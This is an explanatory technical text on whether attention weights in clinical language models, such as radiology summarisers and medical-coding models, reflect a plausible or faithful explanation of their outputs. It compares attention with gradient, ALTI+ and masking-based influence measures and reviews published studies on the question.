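Even a correct ratio of 1.09 might be due to chance. To check, the analyst can measure how much the difference between "pneumonia" and the other output words varies across reports. If the average difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10 over 200 reports, the standard error is $0.10/\sqrt{200} = 0.007$. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.004 to 0.024, which includes zero. This interval is probably too narrow, because MIMIC-CXR has about 3.5 studies per patient and reports on the same patient tend to resemble each other. Resampling whole patients instead of single reports accounts for this.

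Choosing the best head makes chance results more likely. Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads has a real preference and that each measured difference has a standard error of 0.007. If the heads are independent, the largest difference will be about 0.019 on average. With a baseline of 0.11, chance alone would then give a specific ratio of about 1.17, higher than the 1.09 in the example.

To avoid this, the analyst can split the reports by patient into two groups before looking at any weights, then use one group to choose the head, the pooling method and the word lists, and the other to measure the result once. A head that scored high by chance will fall back towards a ratio of 1 on the second group, while a real preference should remain. Neither group should include reports that the summariser saw in training. Alternatively, the analyst can test all 144 heads, report every result and correct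 for the number of tests, for instance by requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035, for each head.

The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. One run is enough for a claim about a specific model that a hospital uses. The claim that "BERT2BERT learns where pneumonia occurs" is about a training method, so testing it requires several models trained from different random starts. The analyst should apply the same selection rule to each model, report the ratio for every run, and include the runs where no suitable head appeared.

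### Comparing attention with experts' judgements

Researchers can also assess attention over many cases by comparing it with the text that experts consider relevant. The best evidence comes from models that assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes, such as BERT-XML. These models usually compute a separate set of attention weights for each code, so researchers can check whether the highlighted words justify that code.

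Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, tested a model called CAML. For each of 100 predicted codes, they took the four-word phrase with the highest attention, added five words on either side, and showed it to a physician. The physician also saw phrases from three other methods and did not know which method had chosen each phrase.

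| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Matching words to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Attention did about as well as simple word matching, and with 100 codes and one physician, a difference of two is negligible. Word matching had an advantage because the researchers left out the cases, about 12 per cent, where no phrase in the note shared a word with the description. Still, attention didn't need to reflect sophisticated medical reasoning to get this score. For heart failure, for example, it selected a passage about a leaking heart valve that the physician didn't find informative, while logistic regression selected "pump systolic dysfunction", which describes the condition directly.

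*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison possible by publishing hospital records with the evidence for each code marked. Professional medical coders, who are trained to assign codes but are not necessarily clinicians, marked 3,934 passages in 302 inpatient records. A second team marked 5,563 passages in 52 records for doctors' billing.

The coders' marks are an imperfect standard. When two coders independently marked the same three records, their agreement was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the billing team, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. They had disagreed partly because they marked the same evidence in different places.

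That problem also affects the scores for attention. The inpatient coders had to mark only enough evidence to justify a code, so a model that highlights a later mention of "hypertension" can lose points for a correct choice. EffectiveCAN, another coding model, had an F1 score of 36.2 out of 100 when its highlights had to match the position of the coders' evidence, and 47.7 when the same word anywhere in the text counted. But the looser measure can count mistakes as correct, such as matching "hr" for "hour" with "hr" for "heart rate".

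*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Maistro and colleagues, 2024) describes the coding model closest to a BERT-based summariser. It has a pretrained encoder followed by a single cross-attention layer, and the researchers trained it from ten random starts. The table compares its attention with that of the two models Cheng and colleagues tested, all on inpatient discharge summaries. The scores are F1 out of 100, with the standard deviation across training runs. For the last column, the researchers also trained the attention weights to match the coders' marks.

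| Model | Runs | Ordinary attention | Attention trained on the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, tested by Cheng and colleagues | 3 | 21.4 ± 12.0 | – |
| EffectiveCAN, tested by Cheng and colleagues | 3 | 36.2 ± 0.6 | 43.0 ± 0.2 |
| Cross-attention model of Edin and colleagues | 10 | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |

Random scores gave an F1 of only 0.4 in the study by Edin and colleagues, so ordinary attention finds the coders' evidence far more often than chance. But attention is unreliable across training runs. One of the three CAML runs did much better than the others, which explains CAML's large standard deviation. A researcher who trained the model only once could have reported either a good or a poor result.

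Edin and colleagues traced much of the variation in their model to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens made up 32.2 per cent of the text but only 5.8 per cent of the marked evidence. A training run's attention agreed less with the coders when more of these tokens were among its top five. Setting their scores to zero raised the average F1 from 36.5 to 40.2. The researchers suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding words in these tokens, and that training doesn't control which tokens the encoder uses. If so, a run with low agreement may be using the same evidence as the others but reading it from a different position.

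### Why agreement shows only plausibility

These scores measure whether attention highlights what an expert would highlight. A high score means an explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because the expert's marks contain no information about how the model reached its answer. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) draws the same distinction in its discussion of attention-based coding models.

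Word matching compares a note with the code's description without using the model, yet the physician found its phrases as informative as the ones selected by attention. A method can therefore select phrases that a doctor finds informative without revealing anything about the model.

Training attention on the coders' marks leads to the same conclusion. Edin and colleagues found that it raised the attention weights' agreement with the marks from 36.6 to 42.2, but the model's accuracy at assigning codes hardly changed (67.7 before and 67.5 after). They also tested a method that estimates each token's importance from how sensitive the output is to it. Its agreement barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.0, though it should have risen too if the model had started to rely on better evidence. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mostly corrected what the attention weights display and left the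 model's underlying logic largely unchanged.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong to an expert. If a summariser writes "pneumonia" because the referring doctor asked about it, and not because the report mentions "consolidation", a faithful explanation would highlight the doctor's question. A radiologist would mark that as a mistake. An explanation that highlighted "consolidation" would score better but hide a serious fault. Agreement with experts is least useful when the model is wrong or is right for a bad reason, which is when a hospital most needs to know what the model relied on.

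In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found real examples that are hard to interpret for this reason. They analysed models from Edin and colleagues, using a method that multiplies the attention weights by a measure of the output's sensitivity. With the best model, the highlighted text included at least one token of the coders' evidence in roughly 80 per cent of cases. But it sometimes also included a drug, such as "acyclovir" for shingles, or a related condition, such as "anxiety" for a depressive disorder.

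A coder would be right not to accept acyclovir as proof of shingles, because doctors also prescribe it for other infections. But the drug and the disease often appear together in hospital notes, so the model may well have used the drug's name to predict the code. If it did, the highlight accurately shows a shortcut, even though it counts as an error when compared with the coders' marks. Deleting "acyclovir" from the notes and checking whether the predicted probability of shingles falls would help show whether the model relied on the word.

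## Whether a high attention weight means a large influence on the output

Influence is how much the output changes when part of the source or of the model changes. An attention weight describes only one step in the calculation of the output. A head can therefore put most of its weight on a word that hardly affects the summary, while a word with a small weight determines which diagnosis the summary states. Experiments on text classifiers, translation and speech recognition suggest that attention weights are a rough guide to influence, usually better than chance but often worse than other measures computed from the same model.

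### Why weight and influence differ

A cross-attention weight is assigned to a position in the encoder's output, and the vector at that position holds information from many words because of context mixing. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* estimates how much of each vector still comes from the word at its own position. After the last encoder layer, that share was 41 per cent in a six-layer German-to-English model and about 47 per cent in a 12-layer multilingual one. If a radiology summariser mixed its vectors to the same extent, more than half of the information the decoder took from the position of "consolidation" would come from other words. Some of the information about the consolidation would also reach the decoder through other positions.

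The size of the vectors matters too, because the decoder multiplies each vector by its weight before adding them up. Suppose a head has these weights when the model predicts "pneumonia":

| Source token | Weight | Vector size | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| consolidation | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| effusion | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The separator has twice the weight of "consolidation" but contributes only a tenth as much.

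Attention sinks are the extreme case, but vector sizes also differ among ordinary words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured these sizes in BERT's self-attention on 992 Wikipedia passages (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). Within a head, the standard deviation of the sizes was 22 per cent of their average. Rarer words tended to have larger vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector size. The attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore gave common words less influence through their smaller vectors, which a picture of the weights can't show.

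The decoder's next word also depends on the words it has already generated. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the influence of the source by adding a little noise to the vectors of the source words and recording how much the probability of the next word varied. They then did the same with the translation so far. In one sentence, the tokeniser split the name "Burtone" into three pieces. The first piece depended almost entirely on the source, while the later pieces also depended on the earlier ones. The word "by" depended mainly on the English text already generated, especially "begin".

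A summariser could produce "onia" after "pneum" with little influence from the source text. It could even produce the start of "pneumonia" this way, if most training summaries that begin "Right lower lobe" continue with that word. An attention diagram would still show lines to the source.

Finally, some heads may be redundant. If two heads both pass on information about the consolidation, switching off either one may change nothing, although switching off both would remove "pneumonia" from the summary. This redundancy would help explain why Baan and colleagues' news summariser could lose more than half of its heads with almost no effect on its score. Source words can be redundant too, for example when a report mentions the consolidation twice.

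### The dispute over classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance. Most of their models used an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. The model then combined the resulting vectors using a single set of attention weights and made its prediction from the result. The texts included hospital discharge summaries, which the models classified by whether the patient had a code for diabetes and by whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

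The table compares the attention weights with two measures of a word's influence on the prediction. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The values are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the last column, the encoder processed each word separately, without mixing in context from other words.

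| Task and class | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no context mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, absent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, present | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anaemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Attention agreed only modestly with gradients and leave-one-out scores when the encoder mixed context, and much better when it didn't. The rank correlation used to measure agreement also counts the order of hundreds of irrelevant words, which may have lowered the figures. But the same noise should have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on most of the data sets those two agreed clearly better with each other than either did with attention.

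Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They found such weights for many texts in every data set. In a negative film review, for example, the model had put a large weight on "waste", and moving the emphasis to "was" gave the same prediction. When the model predicted diabetes, however, changing the weights tended to change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary identify the disease almost on their own.

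Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on models that predicted outcomes such as readmission, death within a year and complications of surgery. For the LSTM models, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. They also replaced the learned attention weights with weights based on each word's importance in a logistic regression, a simpler model that ignores word order. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the score for predicting death fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and the score for knee surgery complications rose from 0.79 to 0.81. Models trained without attention scored 0.74 and 0.66 respectively. So the models needed some way to emphasise informative words, but they could do nearly as well with weights other than those they had learned.

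In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their influence on the output. This is an easier test than one that also traces the information in those vectors back to the original words. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the model chose a different class, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

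Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, which is some evidence that a high weight means a large influence. But in the models that weighted whole sentences, 84 to 90 per cent of decisions stayed the same whichever weight was removed. A text about sport may well contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the sentence with the highest weight.

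They then removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention often beat a random order, but ranking by gradient did better. In every model whose encoder mixed context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. When the encoder didn't mix context, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and attention generally did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the results of Jain and Wallace and suggests that context mixing is a large part of the problem.

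### The reply, and what each side established

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. The average film review has 179 words and the model makes only one yes-or-no prediction, so it is not surprising that many different sets of weights give the same answer.

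Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by forcing the weights to be equal and retraining. On one news task, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task provides little evidence about whether attention explains a model's output. Scores fell more on the medical tasks. They also trained models from eight random starts to see how much attention normally varies. It varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. This makes the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace less surprising, but it is also a reason for caution when interpreting a single model.

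Next, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while using attention as different from the original's as possible. They also gave each model's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help the simpler network too. The F1 scores for the two medical tasks were as follows.

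| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Adversary, moderately different attention | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple network, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple network, weights from a stronger adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

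The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that attention contains information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights worked as well as the LSTM's for anaemia but were much less useful for diabetes. The diabetes comparison is not entirely fair, because that adversary was trained under more pressure to differ from the original and its own F1 score was only 0.690.

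The adversarial models also confirmed part of Jain and Wallace's argument, since a model could match the original's accuracy while distributing its attention quite differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that researchers seeking a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

The two sets of results are compatible, because attention can pick out words that are generally useful for a task without showing which words produced a particular prediction. A claim about one patient's summary depends on which words produced that summary, and neither side showed that attention weights can identify them. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more practical objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why researchers were still debating the faithfulness of attention when other measures of a word's importance already existed.

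### Why the results carry over only partly to summarisers

None of these experiments used a clinical summariser. Jain and Wallace left text-generating models for later work, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter. Cross-attention in a summariser could plausibly give better or worse results.

A classifier makes one decision about the whole text, so an equal mix of all the words may be good enough. A summariser needs different information at each step. To copy "right lower lobe" from one of several sentences, it needs a way to select that sentence, and cross-attention is its only access to the source. Equal weights would probably harm a summariser far more than they harmed the classifiers. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study whose results are consistent with this. Attention agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement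 on tasks that involve two sequences, but was not a faithful explanation on tasks with only one.

On the other hand, the classifiers had a single attention layer, close to the output. A summariser with 144 cross-attention heads has many more ways for one head to duplicate or cancel another, and its decoder can also rely on the words it has already written. Any single weight is therefore likely to be less closely related to the output than in the classifiers.

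The tests also need changing. Serrano and Smith point out that a changed decision is a useful signal when there are five or ten classes, but not when a model chooses from a vocabulary of thousands of words. Almost any disturbance might then change the output. Replacing "Right lower lobe pneumonia" with "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe" would count as a changed decision at the first word, although the diagnosis is the same. A better test keeps the summary fixed and measures the change in each word's probability.

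### Translation and speech models

Ferrando and Costa-jussà view cross-attention more favourably than most of the classifier studies do, arguing that many of its apparent mistakes are informative. In their German-to-English model, 60.6 per cent of the alignment errors for the predicted word were of types in which the highest weight fell on the full stop or end marker. These tokens are attention sinks, which let the decoder take little from the source and continue from the words it has already generated.

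This supports using cross-attention, together with the vector sizes, to judge whether the decoder relied on the source. It is weaker evidence about which source word mattered, because the researchers mostly compared the source as a whole with the translation so far and examined the influence of individual words mainly in one example sentence.

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*. They studied encoder-decoder models that transcribe speech or translate it into text. The source was a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a recording has at each time and frequency. To measure relevance, they hid random parts of the spectrogram 20,000 times per recording and measured how much the model's prediction changed at each output token. They then reduced the results to one relevance score per time step so that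 they could compare the scores with the cross-attention weights.

Their base model, which transcribed English, had six decoder layers of eight heads. The correlations between its cross-attention and the relevance scores were:

| Attention weights used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Single heads, lowest to highest | −0.021 to 0.521 |
| Layer 1, average of heads | 0.111 |
| Layer 6, average of heads | 0.588 |
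| All layers and heads averaged | 0.577 |

Many heads showed little agreement with relevance, particularly in the first two layers, and even the best head did worse than the average of the last layer. This is another reason to distrust a picture of one selected head. Averaging over all the layers worked almost as well as using the best layer, whereas in the translation results it blurred the word alignments. The difference may be due to the task or to what the researchers compared attention with, so an analyst can't assume that either averaging all the layers or using a single layer is best for a summariser.

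To see how much context mixing contributed, Papi and colleagues hid the encoder's output vectors instead of parts of the spectrogram. The correlation between the base model's averaged attention and the relevance scores rose from 0.577 to 0.752. Across all their models and tasks, the correlations for the encoder's output ranged from 0.519 to 0.752. Mixing in the encoder can't explain the remaining disagreement, because this comparison starts from the encoder's output. Likely causes are vector size, the decoder's predictions from the text it has already generated, and errors in the relevance scores.

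### What "half explanation" means

Papi and colleagues describe these results as showing that cross-attention captures about 50 per cent of the input relevance and 52–75 per cent of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are the correlations multiplied by 100. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, not what share of the relevance cross-attention captures. One head had a correlation of −0.021, which cannot be read as a share.

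Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relationship with the other set would account for. That share is 0.35 for a correlation of 0.588 and 0.57 for a correlation of 0.752. These figures describe variation in the scores, not how much of the model's output cross-attention is responsible for.

The researchers also ran a deletion test. They removed the parts of the spectrogram that a method ranked as most relevant, 5 per cent at a time, and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. A higher score means the method found the important parts sooner.

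| Ranking method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Relevance scores, one per time step | 52.9 |
| Relevance scores, full time and frequency detail | 91.3 |

The fair comparison is between 41.2 and 52.9, because both methods rank only time steps. Most of the gap between 41.2 and 91.3 comes from losing frequency detail, which a written report doesn't have. These scores aren't shares of influence, since removing parts in a random order would eventually make the transcription worse too.

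The results may somewhat overstate how closely attention tracks influence in summarisation. In transcription, each word corresponds to a short stretch of sound, and the words come in the same order as the sounds. When the small multilingual model translated English into Italian instead of transcribing it, the correlation for averaged attention dropped from 0.633 to 0.549. A summariser has to leave out most of its source and sometimes write words that don't occur there, so its attention could be an even poorer guide to influence. This would need to be tested on a summarisation model.

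### Weighting attention by vector size

The simplest improvement is to include the size of the vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues rewrite the output of an attention head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the encoder's vector at source position $j$, and $f$ combines the head's value calculation with its part of the transformation that joins the heads. The size-weighted score is the length of each term in the sum:

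$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

To calculate it for a summariser, the analyst applies $f$ for each head to the encoder's final vectors, measures the lengths of the resulting vectors and multiplies them by the attention weights. The vectors $f(x_j)$ don't depend on the output word, so a 250-token report and 144 heads require only 250 × 144 = 36,000 lengths, which can be reused for every word of the summary. Most of the work is programming, because the standard attention output doesn't include these vectors.

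Heads can be combined by adding their weighted vectors and then measuring the length of the sum. Adding the lengths instead would ignore the vectors' directions. For example, if two heads contribute vectors of length 0.60 that point in opposite directions, the vectors cancel out, but their lengths add up to 1.20.

In German-to-English translation, size-weighted attention lowered the alignment error rate in the best layer from 47.7 to 41.4 for the word being predicted, and from 29.8 to 25.0 for the input word. But the layer with the largest average contributions had an error rate of 83.0 for the word being predicted, so large contributions don't identify the layer that aligns words best.

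Alignment error also measures agreement with human judgement, so it tests plausibility. The mathematical argument for including vector size is stronger than this evidence, because the decoder adds up the weighted vectors. But the score describes only a head's contribution to the next vector. It does not account for context mixing or the effects of later layers.

### Following information through the layers with ALTI+

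*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* presents ALTI+, a method that estimates how much each source word and each earlier output word contributes to a prediction. It begins by splitting the result of each attention step into separate vectors, one for each input. In cross-attention, the decoder's own state counts as another input. If $y$ is the result and $t_j$ is the vector from input $j$, the contribution of that input is

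$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - t_j\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - t_k\rVert_1)}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An input whose vector is close to the result gets a large share, and the shares sum to 1. An input whose vector points in the opposite direction to the result gets 0, so the method can't show that a word counted against a diagnosis.

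The next step is to undo the context mixing by multiplying the tables of contributions from all the encoder layers, which gives each source word's share in each final encoder vector. The invented example below uses a single decoder layer at the step where the model predicts "pneumonia". The second column gives each encoder vector's contribution, and the other columns show which words that vector came from.

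| Encoder vector at | Contribution to the result | From "effusion" | From "consolidation" | From "lobe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| consolidation | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| lobe | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The remaining 0.40 comes from the decoder's own state. The total for the word "consolidation" is

$$0.10 \times 0.2 + 0.30 \times 0.5 + 0.20 \times 0.6 = 0.29$$

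Of this 0.29, only 0.15 arrives through the vector at "consolidation". The other 0.14 comes through the vectors at "effusion" and "lobe", so a cross-attention picture would wrongly show it at those words. The same calculation gives 0.11 for "effusion" and 0.20 for "lobe".

With several decoder layers, some information from the source also arrives through the states of earlier output words. ALTI+ adds this in layer by layer:

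$$R^{l} = D^{l} R^{l-1} + C^{l} E$$

$E$ is the table for the whole encoder, $C^l$ holds the contributions of the encoder's vectors in decoder layer $l$, and $D^l$ holds those of the output so far. $R^l$ is the running total for each source word. A similar product of the $D$ tables gives the contribution of each earlier output word.

On the same translation task, the contributions from a single cross-attention layer had an alignment error rate of 38.8, lower than either plain or size-weighted attention. A test with hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source, is better evidence about influence. The researchers disturbed the translation by inserting a marker for an unknown word, and selected the cases where this turned an acceptable translation into one with almost nothing in common with the reference. In those cases, the source's share as measured by ALTI+ fell clearly,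 as it should if the model had stopped using the source.

The method takes fairly little compute, since it needs only one pass through the model and some matrix multiplication, but it requires careful programming. The formulas are written for models like BERT, in which each layer normalises its vectors after adding the new information. T5 normalises them beforehand, so the analyst would have to adapt the code.

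ALTI+ also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the final step that turns the decoder's state into word probabilities. It can estimate how much "consolidation" contributed to the state from which the model predicted "pneumonia", but not why the model gave "pneumonia" a higher probability than "atelectasis". If the association between consolidation and pneumonia lies in a feed-forward network, ALTI+ will not capture it.

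### Gradients

Gradients cover the whole calculation, including the encoder, the feed-forward networks and the final probabilities. The analyst runs the model with the summary fixed, selects one output word and calculates how its probability would respond to a small change in each source word's input vector. A common score multiplies this gradient by the vector itself:

$$s_j = \nabla_{x_j} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X) \cdot x_j$$

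In this formula, $x_j$ is the input vector of source word $j$, before the model mixes in any context. A positive score suggests that the word made the output more likely, and a negative score suggests that the word made it less likely. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also applied gradients to the earlier output words, which is how they traced "by" back to "begin". Replacing the log probability of "pneumonia" with its log probability minus that of "atelectasis" shows which words raised the probability of one diagnosis relative to the other.

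Each output token needs its own backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients, so a 30-token summary needs 30 passes. Gradients can be noisy, and one way to reduce the noise is to average them over copies of the input with slight random changes. With 50 copies, the same summary needs 1,500 passes. The Inseq toolkit can do much of this without custom code.

Gradients can badly understate an input's influence when the model is confident. Suppose the model is choosing only between "pneumonia" and "atelectasis". With the consolidation in the report, the score for "pneumonia" is 8 points higher, which gives it a probability of 0.9997. The gradient of this probability with respect to the score is only 0.0003, so the consolidation would seem unimportant. But if removing it lowers the difference to −1, the probability drops to 0.27 and the model chooses "atelectasis". Using the difference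 between the scores instead of the probability avoids this problem, but a gradient still describes only the effect of small changes.

Some versions report only the length of the gradient, without multiplying it by the input. Kobayashi and colleagues object that this repeats the mistake of plain attention, because it measures how strongly the model would respond to an input but ignores the input's size. Jain and Wallace also warn against treating gradients as the truth. When attention and gradients disagree, at least one is misleading, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

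### Measuring influence in a summariser

Removing parts of the source is slower but closer to the definition of influence. The analyst can follow Papi and colleagues by hiding a random selection of source words many times and recording the probability of each word in a fixed summary. Hiding several words at once also helps to reveal redundant evidence, such as a second mention of the consolidation, which removing one word at a time would miss. For source word $j$ and output word $t$, a simple measure of influence is

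$$I(j,t) = \text{mean} \log p_t\ (j\ \text{visible}) - \text{mean} \log p_t\ (j\ \text{hidden})$$

If the average log probability of "pneumonia" is −0.5 with "consolidation" visible and −2.0 with it hidden, the influence is 1.5. Hiding "consolidation" then typically makes "pneumonia" about 4.5 times less likely ($e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$).

Hiding the encoder's vectors instead of the source words gives a second set of scores, which measure the influence of the vectors that cross-attention weights. If attention agrees well with these scores but poorly with the scores for source words, context mixing in the encoder is probably the main problem. If it agrees with neither, undoing the mixing won't be enough to make attention a good measure of influence.

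The following table compares the methods for a source of 250 tokens and a summary of 30.

| Method | What it leaves out | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | Vector size, context mixing, later layers | One pass |
| Size-weighted attention | Context mixing, later layers | One pass and 36,000 vector lengths |
| ALTI+ | Feed-forward networks, final word probabilities | One pass and table multiplication |
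| Gradients | The effect of large changes | 30 backward passes, or 1,500 with 50 noisy copies |
| Removing one source token at a time | Redundant evidence | 250 passes |
| Hiding random selections | Little, but the altered reports may be unnatural | Up to 20,000 passes, as in Papi and colleagues |

The last method can be slow. Papi and colleagues needed about 27 hours to compute relevance scores for their base model on the English test recordings (about three hours of speech), but about two and a half minutes to generate the transcripts and attention weights. Radiology reports are short, so a few hundred should be manageable. The analyst can increase the number of random selections until the scores stop changing much.

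Unnatural input is harder to avoid. A report with half its words hidden may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's output could change for that reason alone. Hiding whole sentences keeps the remaining text readable but gives less detailed results. For a similar reason, Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights after each removal, so that the mixed vector would not shrink in a way it never did in training.

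The analyst should calculate the agreement between attention and the influence scores separately for diagnoses, copied words and stock phrases. Agreement will probably be high for copied words such as "right lower lobe", because they have an obvious counterpart in the source. A high average over the whole summary could therefore hide poor agreement for a diagnosis such as "pneumonia".

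## Testing whether the model has learned a medical fact

A model has learned a medical fact if it applies a medical relation correctly in different wordings and in new cases, including cases where co-occurrence would lead to the wrong answer. For example, a model that had learned that pneumonia affects lung tissue would diagnose pneumonia from a description of infected lung however the radiologist phrased it, and would not diagnose it merely because the report mentioned the pleura.

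Attention on one report can't show whether the model has learned a medical fact, because in an ordinary case a model that has learned the medical relation would write the same summary as one that has only learned which terms occur together. The analyst needs several versions of a report, chosen so that the two models would write different summaries.

### Editing the source

The simplest test is to change one sentence of the source, keep "Right lower lobe" as the summary so far, and record the probability of "pneumonia" as the next word. If the tokeniser splits the word, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Like the influence measure for hidden words, the log change is the word's log probability with the original report minus its log probability with the edited one.

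The invented report might give these results:

| Edit | Probability of "pneumonia" | Log change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| Remove "No pleural effusion." | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| Remove "Consolidation in the right lower lobe." | 0.10 | 2.08 |

Removing the consolidation sentence makes "pneumonia" eight times less likely in the summary, while removing the effusion sentence barely changes that probability. If the attention picture showed a strong line from "pneumonia" to "pleural", this result would be good evidence that the line does not show the reason for the diagnosis.

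But removing the consolidation sentence also removes the location and the only abnormal finding, so the model may be responding to a report that now looks normal. Changing the sentence to "Scarring in the right lower lobe" is more informative. If the probability of "pneumonia" stays at 0.60 after that edit, the model may be treating almost any abnormality in that lobe as pneumonia. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning, for example to "Right lower lobe consolidation", shows how much the probability changes with wording alone.

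The probability of "pneumonia" can also fall because the model assigns more probability to a synonym. If "pneumonia" drops from 0.80 to 0.30 while "infection" rises from 0.05 to 0.50, the diagnosis has hardly changed. The analyst can add up the probabilities of equivalent words, or generate a new summary for each edited report and check the diagnosis.

### Paired reports

Single edits show which sentences matter in one case. The analyst can find out which rule the model follows by writing sets of reports in which the anatomical site and the usual co-occurrence would lead to different diagnoses. For pneumonia, these sets include reports with consolidation but no effusion, and reports with an effusion but no consolidation. The table gives the share of summaries that diagnose pneumonia, using invented results for two models on 100 sets of four reports.

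| Report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation and effusion | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Consolidation only | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Effusion only | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The two models behave almost identically when both findings are present or both are absent, which covers most of the reports in an ordinary test set. They differ in the other two rows, where only one finding is present. Adding consolidation raises model A's share by 0.755 on average, and adding an effusion raises it by 0.035. For model B, the figures are 0.425 and 0.375, so it relies on effusions nearly as much as on consolidation. A small effect from effusions is reasonable, since pneumonia often causes them.

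Model A may still have learned only that the words "consolidation" and "pneumonia" occur together. Ruling this out requires testing it on reports where "consolidation" appears but does not imply pneumonia, and on reports that describe consolidation without using the word.

| New sentence | Correct response | Response if the model only associates the words |
|---|---|---|
| "Consolidation in the right lower lobe has cleared." | Pneumonia becomes unlikely | Pneumonia stays likely |
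| "Right lower lobe consolidation due to known bleeding." | Pneumonia becomes unlikely | Pneumonia stays likely |
| "Airspace opacity in the right lower lobe." | Pneumonia stays likely | Depends on how often this phrase occurs with "pneumonia" |

"No consolidation" would be a weaker test because the phrase is so common in normal reports that a model can learn to follow it with a stock Impression. The analyst should therefore search the training reports for each new sentence and give more weight to those that rarely or never occur there.

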